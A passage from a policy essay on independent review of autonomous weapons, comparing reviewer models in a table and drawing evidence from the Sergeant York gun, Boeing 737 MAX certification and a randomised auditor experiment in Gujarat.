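| Test director, in Kelly's bill | Independent of buyers but under the secretary | A weapon that can work unsupervised, a significant update or a new environment | Yes, with no waiver | Test standards | Manual skills, retraining and protected reporting |
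| Existing review made law, in the Senate text | Officials decide and the test director checks performance | Largely as now | Yes, but the future of waivers is unclear | Little beyond the law itself | Ability to supervise and stop attacks |
| Revised directive, in the House text | The Pentagon writes its own rules | As the Pentagon decides, with planning software included | As the Pentagon decides | As the Pentagon decides | Named people responsible for each use of force |
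| New command | Low, because it uses the weapons | Operational tests of robotic and autonomous systems | Not clearly, though its test results would carry weight | Nothing specified | Joint training and doctrine |
| Panel with outside members | Partial | New weapons and changes within its mandate | Only if the government agrees | Findings lodged in confidence | Crew trials, if it demands them |
| International body | Outside any one government | Whatever states submit or a treaty requires | Only under a treaty | Common standards | Shared standards for training and trials |
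| Supplier | Outside government but paid by it | A sale or a new use | Only for its own product | Its terms, if it chooses | Human involvement, if the contract requires it |

Secrecy most hinders the reviewers whom the public would trust most. Even a simple limit can be worth hiding, because an enemy who knew that the radar hunter searches for only forty minutes could switch off its radars until the search ended. But a government could safely publish how many weapons its reviewers had examined, how many they had rejected or sent back, and how many reviews had included trials with real crews. Those figures would show whether reviews ever block a weapon, which nobody outside the Pentagon can now tell.

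Expertise is scarce everywhere, and an office with a veto but no specialists in electronic warfare would have to trust the programme's own engineers. The House Armed Services Committee proposed regional test hubs and a central register of test facilities, including those of universities and companies. Independent reviewers could use these to find help, but they would need to check whether a laboratory also worked for the weapon's maker.

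The speed of review depends more on how much reviewers have to examine than on who they are. If programmers update the radar hunter every two weeks, reviewing every version means 26 reviews a year. That falls to two or three if only one update in ten affects targeting or the display and the rest can go ahead after standard tests. Someone outside the programme should decide which updates need review, because the programme's staff could otherwise speed up approval by describing a new target signature as routine maintenance.

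### Evidence that independence changes results

No study appears to have compared autonomous weapons that had independent review with similar ones that did not. The best American example of independent review in weapons testing is the Sergeant York, a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun that the Army wanted in the 1980s. The newly created office of the test director found that the gun did not protect troops adequately in simulated combat. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled it in August 1985, after the government had spent about $1.8 billion. The director had no veto, so the case shows that an independent finding can be enough if the person in charge is willing to listen, but not how often that happens.

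The Boeing 737 MAX is a warning about letting manufacturers review their own products. The American regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's employees, and congressional investigators concluded in 2020 that this created conflicts of interest. However, they could not show what a fully independent review would have found.

Stronger evidence comes from pollution control. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their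 pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot separate the effect of independence from that of the repeated measurements. Repeating a chimney measurement is also easier than reconstructing a strike behind enemy lines. Still, the experiment suggests that a reviewer's honesty depends heavily on who chooses and pays the reviewer, and on whether anyone checks the work. On that evidence, even a test director with the power to certify is only partly independent if the defense secretary controls the director's budget.

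The Pentagon could produce better evidence from its own programmes. Its test office oversees only a minority of fast-track programmes, so the Pentagon could eventually use an incident repository to compare the faults that troops found in weapons with and without that oversight. The comparison would need care, because the office presumably chooses the riskier programmes, which may have more faults even if its oversight is effective.
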